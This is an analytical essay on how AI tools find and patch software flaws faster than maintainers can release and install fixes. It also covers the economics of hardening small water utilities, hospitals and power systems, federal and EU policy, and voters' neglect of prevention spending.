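DARPA ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 to see whether AI systems could find and patch flaws with no human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how it worked. Of 42 teams, seven reached the final, where each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. Their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, searching real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws, mostly modelled on old ones. A system could earn up to two points for an input that triggered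 a flaw, and up to six for a patch that removed it without breaking the program.

Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Early press reports gave lower percentages for the final because DARPA had first counted 70 planted flaws. The average patch took 45 minutes.

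The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them, all in Java programs. They wrote none for the six flaws in C, the older language that DARPA's TRACTOR project is trying to replace. Six flaws are too few to prove much, but a lot of old infrastructure runs on C.

According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the average cost was about $152 per task. A task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw existed, or a verdict on somebody else's bug report, so $152 is not the price of a patch. The figure is based on $359,000 spent on computing and language models, and excludes two years of work by the people who built the systems. Even so, the cost is low enough that a lack of money for computing is unlikely to hold up most patches.

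The competition was easier than ordinary software work in two ways. All the scored programs came with harnesses, small test programs that feed them input, and the organisers did not score five projects that lacked them. Automatic tests also decided whether a patch was good enough, whereas a maintainer has to consider whether a patch will slow the program down, break other people's add-ons or confuse whoever takes over the code. The results are good evidence that AI can find and patch flaws cheaply in well-prepared projects, but nobody had to persuade a maintainer to accept a patch or a hospital to install one. The top three teams shared $8.5 million in prizes, while DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for getting the tools into real infrastructure software.

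### Found and fixed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not yet willing to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Outside security firms check many of the findings before maintainers receive them, and Anthropic sends others straight to the maintainers.

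OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, is a set of models and tools for finding flaws, testing them in isolation and proposing fixes (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation*, 2026). One of these tools had scanned about 30,000 codebases by June, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). In a related programme, Patch the Planet, security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them and help to write the patches (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026). The programme covered 19 projects in its first week (Tech Edition, *OpenAI launches Patch the Planet to strengthen open-source software security*).

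Google has an AI agent called Big Sleep that looks for flaws and another called CodeMender that writes patches. In October 2025 Google DeepMind said that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people had checked each one.

| Programme | Date | Flaws found or reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | August 2025 | 54 | 43 (80%) |
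| AI Cyber Challenge, real flaws | August 2025 | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Mozilla using Mythos Preview on Firefox | By May 2026 | 271 | 271 (100%) |
| Patch the Planet, first week | June 2026 | 51 | 19 (37%) |
| Anthropic, open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 (6%) |
| Anthropic, open-source projects | 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |
| OpenAI's Codex Security | By June 2026 | Not published | Over 500,000, judged automatically |
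| Google's CodeMender | By October 2025 | Not published | 72 |

The competition counted a flaw as fixed once a patch passed the tests, while Anthropic counts it only once the maintainers have released a patch. OpenAI's half a million fixes probably include many minor problems, and the figure is little help in estimating the backlog without the number of flaws found.

Anthropic's count is the most useful because it covers the same programme at two dates. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. Over the 164 days between, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number patched by about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more.

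The true backlog may be smaller, because Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an outside check may be false alarms. *About this dashboard* (2026) says Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November. In May, Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days before a finder publishes the details. Nearly six months later, the share patched had doubled, but only to about one in eight.

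Confirmed flaws also wait to be reported to maintainers. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of them had been reported. Some of the rest were duplicates or not worth fixing, though Anthropic also blames a lack of capacity for checking and reporting.

Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details, and he thought there was "something fishy" about the data (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). The security company VulnCheck could find only 27 fixed flaws on the dashboard when Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories. By November the dashboard named nearly a hundred flaws with public catalogue numbers, which answers part of the complaint. Finders have a decent reason to withhold the rest, since describing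 an unpatched flaw also helps attackers.

Mozilla's result suggests that a shortage of staff limits patching more than technical difficulty does. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla employs engineers to work on it, and they fixed all 271 flaws. Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic's explanation is that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The customers may also have picked the easy flaws, but Anthropic's explanation seems to account for most of the gap with open-source projects.

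Meanwhile, finding flaws keeps getting cheaper. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes a hobbyist who used an OpenAI model to find a severe flaw in Ubuntu operating system code within two hours. He spent about $5,000 to find several. OpenAI's researchers reported 948 possible problems in the Linux kernel, the core of that system, and said they had prepared patches, which somebody still has to review.

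### Why the work piles up on maintainers

A patch to shared code is close to a best-shot good, because once one person writes a sound patch, everyone can use it. A thousand companies may depend on the same library, each hoping that another will pay an engineer to maintain it. In Varian's model, the work can fall to the party with less to gain, and in open source it has often fallen to someone with no budget.

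Only the maintainers can put a patch into the official version, so even a good patch from an outsider does nothing for most users until a maintainer finds time to read it. The patch is a public good, but the maintainers' time is a common-pool resource, because anyone can send a report and each report leaves less time for the others. The sender gets the credit, and sometimes a bounty, while the maintainers spend the time reviewing the report. When AI lets people produce reports with almost no effort, we should expect too many of them, even if every one is correct.

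Many AI-written reports of flaws are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, ended its bounty scheme in January 2026 after a flood of worthless ones. In March the bounty company HackerOne paused a scheme that paid for flaws in widely used open-source software because maintainers could no longer keep up with the discoveries, The Hacker News reports. Even good reports can arrive too fast, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly so they had time to design patches. Patch the Planet is a sensible response because it pays experts to throw out bad reports and help with the good ones. OpenAI says more than 30 projects have joined, including curl, while Anthropic has reported flaws in 680 projects.

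The shortage of maintainers is much older than the AI tools. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypted traffic for much of the web. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies then set up a fund for such projects. In 2021 volunteers spent weeks on emergency work after a severe flaw was found in Log4j, the free logging tool they maintained, which was used in a huge number of business programs. In 2024 an attack on XZ, a compression tool maintained by one tired volunteer, exploited the shortage itself. The attacker spent about two years helping him and earning his trust, then hid code in XZ that would have opened many Linux machines to intruders. A Microsoft engineer found the code after noticing that his logins took half a second longer than usual.

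In a 2024 survey by the company Tidelift, 60% of maintainers were unpaid. Funders now include Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for work on software that many others depend on, and the Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega project, which gives security grants. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, partly to help maintainers deal with bugs found by AI. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, that would pay for about 83 engineers for one year, or one for every eight projects on Anthropic's dashboard.

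AI companies give much more in access to their models than in cash. Anthropic launched Glasswing with up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak for organisations with few security resources. Credits help find flaws and draft patches, and they cost the company that gives them less than their list price, but they don't provide maintainers with an income.

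Defenders also need a common name for each flaw. The CVE catalogue gives each publicly known flaw a number, so that a maintainer's warning and a hospital's list of software refer to the same thing. The catalogue is nearly a pure public good, and in 2025 its operator, the non-profit MITRE, depended on a contract with one American agency, CISA. That April, MITRE warned that the money would run out the next day, and CISA extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. Some of the catalogue's board members set up a foundation to look for other funders, and the EU opened its own database.

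The catalogue survived, and the maintainers of the web language PHP were still getting numbers from it in October 2026. But defenders can't tell how urgent a flaw is from its number alone. NIST, the US standards institute, adds severity scores and lists of affected products, and it fell thousands of entries behind in 2024.

### PHP, from first signs to patch

About 70% of websites run on PHP, which is open source. The foundation behind it has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). A developer noticed signs of a problem during an outside audit in 2024, but the security team feared publishing the wrong fix and had many other duties. In a statement reported in ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026), the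 foundation admits that work stopped and restarted for months.

In 2026 the foundation set up a larger security team and began working with Alpha-Omega. The security firm Calif started another audit on 30 July, using OpenAI's tools. Less than two weeks later, by 11 August, one of its researchers had shown that the flaw could let a stranger take control of a server. The patch came out ten weeks after that, on 21 October. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the patch was delayed because it needed major changes to PHP's engine. The foundation says that AI helped it check reports and group those with the same cause, but that a person made every decision and worked on every patch.

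Tom's Hardware also raises the possibility that the flaw was effectively harmless until the researchers showed it could be exploited, if nobody could have worked out how without AI. That might justify leaving old flaws alone if only a few trusted people had the models. In the defensive-diffusion scenario, attackers have them too, so somebody would probably have found this flaw before long.

The patch's release also went badly. The foundation and its partners had planned it for 22 October, but brought it forward by a day after details leaked on the 20th. Early exploits were circulating by the time people could download the patch.

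The owners then had to install the fix, but 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer get support. There is no official fix for version 8.1 or older. Some owners will get an adapted patch from the company that supplies their operating system. The rest have to move to a newer version, which can mean rewriting parts of the website. A small charity may not know who wrote its site. In its statement, the foundation asked the companies, hosting providers and governments that rely on PHP for steady funding. That money would pay for the next patch, but not for rewriting the charity's website.

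### How many machines are still exposed

Suppose owners patch half of the remaining machines every h days. After t days the share still exposed is

2^(−t/h)

If half of the remaining unpatched machines get the patch every 60 days, 94% of machines are still exposed when an exploit appears five days after the patch is released. If half get it every 10 days, 71% are still exposed. Reducing that to 10% would require patching half of the remaining machines about every 1.5 days.

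The formula holds only if every machine eventually gets the patch. If a share u of machines never gets it, the exposed share is u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/h). The lower half of this table uses the PHP figure of 73% for u, which is pessimistic because some of those owners will upgrade.

| | Half-life 60 days | Half-life 10 days | Half-life 1.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All machines get the patch: exposed on day 5 | 94% | 71% | 10% |
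| All machines get the patch: exposed on day 30 | 71% | 13% | Almost none |
| 73% never do: exposed on day 5 | 98% | 92% | 76% |
| 73% never do: exposed on day 30 | 92% | 76% | 73% |

The figures for day 5 understate the benefit of faster patching. If every machine gets the patch, the average machine is exposed to the exploit for about 82 days with the 60-day half-life, but only 10 days with the shorter half-life. This difference matters a great deal against criminals who attack victims one at a time, but less against a worm that reaches every unpatched machine in an afternoon.

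The slower case is close to what researchers have measured. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that CISA listed as already exploited. Mass attacks typically began within five days. The 2025 edition looked at such flaws in devices that connect a company's network to the internet. Companies fully fixed only about 54% of them during the year, and the median fix took 32 days.

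Many organisations don't aim to patch quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

Attackers are getting faster. Releasing a patch gives them a clue by showing what was wrong with the old code. One of the paper's two authors used an AI model from 2024 to exploit several serious known flaws within hours, using only the published descriptions and the projects' public histories. If the exploit appears on day 0, as it did with PHP, installing patches faster can shorten the period of danger but cannot prevent it.

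Some central protection is possible. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a general procedure that OpenAI has proposed for flaws like those in PHP. Selected hosting providers and security companies would get early warning before the public release, so that they could test temporary protections or write filters that block malicious traffic. Cloudflare and others helped to prepare such protections for PHP. A filter can cover thousands of websites whose owners have never heard of the flaw. But each additional company that gets early notice makes a leak more likely.

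### Who gains when both sides have the tools

Murphy and Stone argue that organisations slow to modernise, which they call trailing-edge organisations, will lose from AI even if well-run technology companies gain. These organisations have old software and few security staff, and many get away with it because skilled criminals are scarce and can find better victims. Low spending may even be rational while the chance of an attack is small. But AI makes each extra attack cheaper, so smaller victims become worth attacking, and it shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and its use.

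Murphy and Stone's main case is the credit agency Equifax. In March 2017 the developers of a free web tool announced a serious flaw in it, and Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Intruders got in two months later and took records on about 148 million Americans. The patch and the government's warning were both free. An internal audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a proper inventory of software, but Equifax had not followed through. Murphy and Stone think AI could have found the forgotten application, but a company still has to connect such a tool to its own peculiar systems and pay to keep it running.

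They also describe what happened after Heartbleed was patched. The fix was simple, and owners of ordinary web servers could install it quickly. Users of industrial equipment had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to test it and rebuild the product's software, and they never got the fix if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful, because earlier bug-finding tools helped defenders more than attackers. Fuzzers, for example, feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Google has run a free fuzzing service for open-source projects since 2016, and by 2023 it had helped maintainers find and fix more than 10,000 security flaws. Maintainers have coped with automated bug-finding before, at least when a rich company paid for it and the reports came with an input that reproduced the bug. Even so, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment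 Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient and want bounties to cover more than technology companies' products.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the evidence from fuzzers is about finding and fixing flaws, while Murphy and Stone are mostly worried about installation. They accept that AI will help companies write patches faster, but don't think slow patch-writing is what leaves most organisations exposed. This seems right for Equifax, though the open-source backlog of 2026 suggests that slow repair is now also a problem. Murphy and Stone also cite a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides tends to favour attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. A company like Google may therefore get safer as the tools improve, while a small manufacturer using the same open-source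 code gets less safe.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting in Washington, where one participant predicted that AI would let defenders close flaws at a speed and scale that attackers could not match. But participants thought that organisational and regulatory friction slowed defensive AI more than the technology did. Suppliers also rarely have to pay for the harm caused by flaws in their products, and participants discussed liability as one remedy.

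OpenAI is also asking whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to regain access to machines they own but no longer control, and then patch them. It imagines permanent scanning of the whole internet that would either alert website owners or install the patch itself. A single funder could then protect the charity with the forgotten website, and installation would no longer depend on millions of separate owners. But patches sometimes break things. If a patch that a hospital hadn't requested stopped its appointment system from working, the hospital would need to know whom to contact for help.

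## Hardened infrastructure: small utilities and hospitals that cannot afford protection

Patches protect water plants, hospitals and power companies less well than they protect websites, because much of the equipment is too old to patch or cannot be shut down to install one. These organisations also need hardening, which means arranging equipment so that an intruder can do little damage and staff can keep the service running. Most of this work has to be done site by site, and the United States alone has about 170,000 water and wastewater systems, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), an audit by Congress's watchdog.

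### What hardening involves

A water company has office computers that send bills and control systems that open valves, run pumps and add chemicals. If they share a network, someone who tricks a clerk into opening an email may eventually reach the systems that add chlorine. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, has published detailed advice on separating the two. Operators should list the systems they cannot do without, trace every connection to them, including those that suppliers use for remote repairs, and build points where staff can disconnect those systems. They should then test the plan and keep a paper copy. In the agency's example, an imaginary power company disconnects in five stages, starting with employees' remote logins and ending with complete isolation.

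Separation is only one of the measures an operator needs:

| | Water | Hospitals | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Billing computers cannot reach the pumps | Visitors' wifi cannot reach the drug pumps | Office email cannot reach the substations |
| New equipment | Controllers that can require a password | Scanners that do not run an obsolete version of Windows | Controllers that can check who sent a command |
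| Manual fallback | Staff turn valves by hand | Nurses use paper charts | Crews close breakers on site |
| Spare parts | A controller with its program already loaded | Clean laptops | Transformers, which can take years to arrive |
| Practised recovery | Rebuild the controls from an offline copy | Restore patient records from an offline copy | Restart a dead grid in the right order |

Some of these measures prevent failures, while others shorten them. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

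A simple formula covers both kinds of measure:

expected yearly loss = chance of an outage in a year × days it lasts × loss per day

If a plant has a 4% chance each year of a ten-day outage that costs $100,000 a day, its expected loss is $40,000 a year. Halving either the chance or the length of the outage would save $20,000 a year. Faster recovery also helps after a flood or a failed software update, so the operator can benefit even if it is never hacked. But recovery cannot make stolen medical records private again, and a patient in intensive care may not survive the first hour without working equipment.

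Recovery is also harder when many operators need it at once. The Australian Signals Directorate expects them to compete for the same suppliers, fuel, chemicals and repair specialists. A plan that would work for one town may fail if fifty towns call the same contractor. Isolating systems also creates problems, since they miss patches and staff have to carry files to them on memory sticks that may be infected.

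CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wants infrastructure operators to be able to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reports. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, and many small plants do not have four operators.

### Why size matters so much

A security team that costs $120,000 a year comes to $40 a customer for a utility with 3,000 customers, and 12 cents for one with a million. The larger utility would probably need a larger team, but not one 333 times as large.

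The operator also bears only part of the loss from an outage. Suppose a serious attack would cost the small utility $200,000 in repairs and lost sales, and its customers and neighbours another $2 million, because restaurants close and the hospital has to send patients elsewhere. The team cuts the yearly chance of such an attack from 6% to 1%. This is worth $10,000 a year to the utility and $110,000 to everyone together, so the team isn't worth $120,000 even if the utility counts every loss in the region. The result changes if several utilities share it:

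| Utilities sharing the team | Yearly cost to each | Cost per customer | Worth it to the utility alone? | Worth it to everyone together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120,000 | $40 | No | No |
| 5 | $24,000 | $8 | No | Yes |
| 20 | $6,000 | $2 | Yes | Yes |

These figures are invented, and a team with twenty clients could not give each the attention it would give one. But they suggest that the cheapest way to protect small utilities is often for them to share a team rather than each buy its own protection. If five share, externalities are still a problem, and somebody would have to subsidise the team or require the utilities to hire it, whereas twenty would have a reason to pay for it themselves if someone organised them.

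Even borrowing has fixed costs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees water security, lends money for water projects through a programme that normally charges a $25,000 application fee and about $156,000 for processing. For a town of 3,000 people, those fees come to about $60 per person before any work begins. According to WaterWorld's *EPA waives WIFIA fees for small communities seeking water infrastructure loans*, the EPA is waiving both fees in fiscal years 2026 and 2027 for communities of up to 25,000 people, but they still have to repay the loans.

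Some larger utilities also have serious security weaknesses. According to The Driller, a trade magazine, an EPA review of 1,062 drinking water systems serving about 193 million people found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them. Those 97 serve 26.6 million people, an average of about 274,000 each. Utilities of that size can afford a security team, so at some of them the obstacle is more likely to be neglect than lack of money.

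### When one plant's weakness is everyone's problem

The weakest-link model fits networks in which an intruder can move from one organisation to the next, such as hospitals that share a records system. It fits most water plants poorly, because one town's pipes and controls usually do not connect to the next town's. When hackers made a tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, the town switched to manual control, and neighbouring towns still had water.

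How a government should measure coverage depends on whether water systems are isolated from each other. GAO found that about 80% of American community water systems serve only about 8% of the population. If the systems are isolated, a rule that exempts the small ones still protects the water of about 92% of people. But if an intruder could get from any system into the others, exempting the small ones would make the rule nearly useless.

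Plants that aren't connected to each other can still share a weakness if they use the same supplier. In late 2023 hackers linked to Iran got into the same make of controller at several American water systems, in some cases because nobody had changed the factory password, 1111. The attack did not spread from one plant to another. The manufacturer could have removed the password weakness everywhere by making customers choose a new one during installation, which would have cost far less than sending an expert to every plant.

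More attacks followed in 2026. In July the FBI said that 27 water providers in at least seven states had reported incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure* (2026), which gives the FBI figure, links these attacks to Iranian groups. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026) reports that attacks in recent years have forced dozens of utilities to go offline, switch to manual operation or suspend billing.

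### Electricity bills, water rates and hospital margins

Private American power companies are in the best position to pay. They submit their costs to a state regulator, which decides how much they can add to customers' bills. Federal security standards bind operators of the high-voltage grid, so a regulator can hardly call the spending unnecessary. But these companies usually earn a profit on equipment and not on wages, which gives them a reason to prefer new hardware to recovery drills. The federal standards also leave out most local power lines.

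Most water systems depend on local rates. The council that sets them answers to the people who would suffer in an outage, so in principle it should take their losses into account, but residents notice a higher bill more than an attack that never happened. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, blames chronic underfunding on this dependence on local political will. Security also competes with more obvious needs. *Broke and On Their Own* (Walton 2026) reports that very small systems generally have the country's worst problems with contamination, broken pipes and low pressure.

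Hospitals are the least able to pay for protection. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, sets the prices it pays them, and private insurers negotiate theirs in advance, so a hospital that spends more on backups cannot simply add the cost to its bills. The consultancy Chartis estimated in 2025 that 46% of rural hospitals were running at an operating loss.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become common and thinks that firms able to withstand them will overtake less careful rivals. This more hopeful argument could persuade a bank to spend more on protection, but it is less likely to persuade a water company, whose customers cannot switch to a safer one.

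### Change Healthcare

The attack on Change Healthcare in 2024 shows how far losses can spread from one weak point. Change passes claims and payments between insurers, hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year and belonged to UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer.

On 12 February criminals used a stolen password to enter a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They copied patients' data and, on 21 February, encrypted Change's systems. UnitedHealth immediately cut Change off from the rest of its network, which contained the attack but also left thousands of hospitals and pharmacies without the service. Change's older backups were in the same environment as its main systems, so the attackers locked those as well. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million and rebuilt much of the technology from scratch. Most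 pharmacy services returned in about two weeks, but some other services took months.

| Who | Losses | What softened them |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | About $3.1 billion in 2024 | It still made a profit of $14.4 billion |
| Hospitals | 94% of nearly 1,000 surveyed reported financial harm, and a third said the attack disrupted more than half their revenue | Insurers paid many claims late, and hospitals could get loans and advances |
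| Doctors' practices | In another survey, 80% lost revenue from unpaid claims and 55% used personal money for expenses | The same loans and advances |
| Patients | Delayed medicines and treatment approvals, and stolen data on about 190 million people | Free credit monitoring |

The surveys come from the American Hospital Association and the American Medical Association, which were both campaigning for relief, and practices in trouble were probably more likely to answer. Much of the missing revenue was late rather than lost. UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion interest-free, and Medicare advanced more than $3 billion and recovered almost all of it within months. The permanent losses outside UnitedHealth were therefore much smaller than the payments that were interrupted, though nobody seems to have added them up. These losses include interest on other loans, claims that missed a deadline,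 and months of extra paperwork.

UnitedHealth had revenue of about $400 billion that year, and a second login check costs very little, so lack of money does not explain the failure. A rural hospital could not have prevented the attack by spending more on its own security. A contract with a second claims processor or enough cash to survive a month without payments would have helped, but a hospital that loses money every year can afford neither. A good part of the harm fell on people who had no say in how UnitedHealth ran its portal.

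### What Washington offers in late 2026

CISA is the main source of free federal help, and it has been shrinking. About 1,000 people, nearly a third of the staff, left in the first months of Donald Trump's second term. MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs* reports that the agency had 2,389 employees by January 2026.

The government is hiring at CISA while proposing to cut it. CISA has added more than 200 people and expects to add over 400 more in the coming months, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. That would bring it to about 3,000 if nobody had left since January, compared with 3,732 budgeted positions before the earlier cuts. The 2027 budget request would eliminate 867 positions, including 120 of the 145 in the division that runs CISA's voluntary partnerships. MeriTalk puts the total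 cut at $386 million, while ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* gives about $700 million, perhaps because they start from different baselines. In August, House Democrats asked GAO to find out how the staff losses had affected CISA's work (Greig 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

The help that remains may not reach small operators. CISA has begun assessing whether some operators could work in isolation, but these assessments rely on regional offices that lost many of their staff. Its new strategy concentrates resources on systems whose failure would do the most damage nationally (MeriTalk, *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*). This is sensible for a smaller agency, but a plant with 3,000 customers will be a low priority.

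Federal grants are also small for the number of organisations that need them. The main programme for state and local cybersecurity gave out $280 million in fiscal year 2024, according to IBM's *Is the water safe?*. If all of it had gone to water and wastewater systems, each would have received about $1,650. The programme's original authority ran out in September 2025, and in August 2026 the American Water Works Association, an industry group, was still asking Congress to renew it. An EPA programme offered $11.75 million for ten projects that protect water systems from cyberattacks and extreme weather, but only midsize and large systems could apply.

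Operators can also learn about attacks from information-sharing centres. In September 2025, CISA stopped funding the centre for state and local governments, which then began charging its members. This turned a nearly public good into a club good, so a small county that cannot pay may miss a warning. By contrast, The Driller's *Water Facilities Have Increased Cybersecurity, but Most Still Fall Short* reports that WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, opened its briefings to about 25,000 members of the National Rural Water Association that serve 3,300 people or fewer. It also warns that many small utilities don't know about free resources or lack the technical help to use them.

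Two newer schemes provide people and equipment as well as advice. Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas, gives water utilities free help from government experts and companies such as Microsoft and Google. The Water Watch Center, which the rural association and a group of volunteer hackers launched in August, pays security firms to monitor rural utilities. It was helping utilities in 26 states by November (Geller (2026), *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). More than 100 systems had contacted it, or roughly one for every 250 of the association's small members (Teale (2026), *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). This is quick progress for three months, and sharing a central monitoring team makes economic sense for small plants, but monitoring does not replace old controllers or supply spare ones.

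### Rules for water, in America and Europe

In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their existing inspections of drinking water systems. Three states sued, with support from the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association, and a court suspended the rule. The EPA withdrew it that October.

No federal rule has replaced it. A 2018 law already required systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and write emergency plans. Aspen Digital reports that over 70% of the systems the EPA inspected were violating that law. A bill in Congress would let an independent body, under EPA oversight, write minimum security standards for water systems.

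Mondaq's *New York’s New Water Systems And Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations* describes binding cybersecurity rules that New York has adopted on its own for drinking water systems serving more than 3,300 people. These systems must review their weaknesses every year, start fixing any they find within 120 days, report attacks within 24 hours and give operators an hour of basic training. Systems serving more than 50,000 must also monitor their networks and put a qualified person in charge of security. The state offers grants to help with the cost.

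The European Union has a much broader law, the NIS2 directive, which covers energy, health, drinking water, wastewater and other sectors. Covered organisations must manage their risks (including those from suppliers), plan for recovery and give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most organisations with fewer than 50 employees and turnover of no more than €10 million are exempt, but member states must include some of them, such as the only provider of an essential service.

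Enforcement of the NIS2 directive started late. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law. The European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 that November and sent a second warning to 19 of them in May 2025. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to make compliance easier. NIS2 has no dedicated fund for small operators, and customers would ultimately pay any fine imposed on a municipal water company for failing to protect them.

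### Who should pay for a mandate?

Operators argue that an unfunded mandate takes money from other needs. A small town that has to hire a security consultant may postpone replacing a pipe, and the pipe may be the greater danger to health. A rule that suits a large city could also create more paperwork than a two-person utility can handle. After the attacks in the summer of 2026, AWWA (2026) asked Congress for federal funding and for rules that take account of each system's size and complexity. It supports the bill for a standards body, so it objects more to the cost and design of mandates than to mandates themselves.

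The EPA's head of water policy called many cybersecurity improvements "free or low-cost", and the agency removed 350 weaknesses at 277 water systems in 2025, according to WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025*. According to GAO, water systems spend first on the clean water that the law requires, so voluntary security gets whatever money is left. On this view, a mandate would give managers a reason to ask the council for security funding.

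Both sides are right about different measures. Changing a factory password or taking a pump controller off the public internet takes a few hours, and there seems to be little reason to let any utility refuse. Building a separate control network, replacing old controllers and keeping spares takes money that a town of 3,000 may not have. The high rate of violations under the 2018 law suggests that such a town, if ordered to comply, would often write a plan and do little more. A government could require the quick measures everywhere now, and require the expensive ones only as it pays for them.

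## Why governments may not fill the gap before a disaster

The standard solution to free-riding is taxation. A national government could collect 10 from each of the ten cities and build the sewage network, and no council could hold back in the hope that the others would pay. Taxes also make some people pay for protection they don't want. Dinerstein calls these people "forced riders" in *From Asteroid Defense to Vaccines*, and they can vote against politicians who support the taxes. But governments also spend too little on protection that hardly anyone opposes.

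There are four main reasons governments may not fill the gap. Voters may reward help after a disaster more than protection before it, and successful protection is hard to notice. The work also often needs many agencies to act together, and part of the benefit goes to other countries.

### Do voters reward prevention?

The best-known evidence comes from American floods, storms and fires. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,000 counties from 1988 to 2004. The federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

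Preparedness spending saved much more than it cost. When it rose by 1%, damage in the next election cycle fell by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the extra 1% cost $6.7 million and saved about $49 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. A flood barrier also keeps working in later cycles. Healy and Malhotra value each cycle's savings at about two-thirds of the previous cycle's, to allow for interest and wear, which brings the total to about $15 per dollar.

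This figure is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average for past projects, and the next project may save less if officials started with the most urgent ones. But even $3 would be a good return.

Voters rewarded relief spending. Raising it in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for about every $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no measurable gain, even for projects that started and finished within a single term, which suggests the reason isn't just that a later president gets the credit. Voters also didn't reward relief spent on shared purposes, such as clearing debris. Only payments to individuals won votes, which is discouraging for defences like sewage laboratories that don't pay individuals anything.

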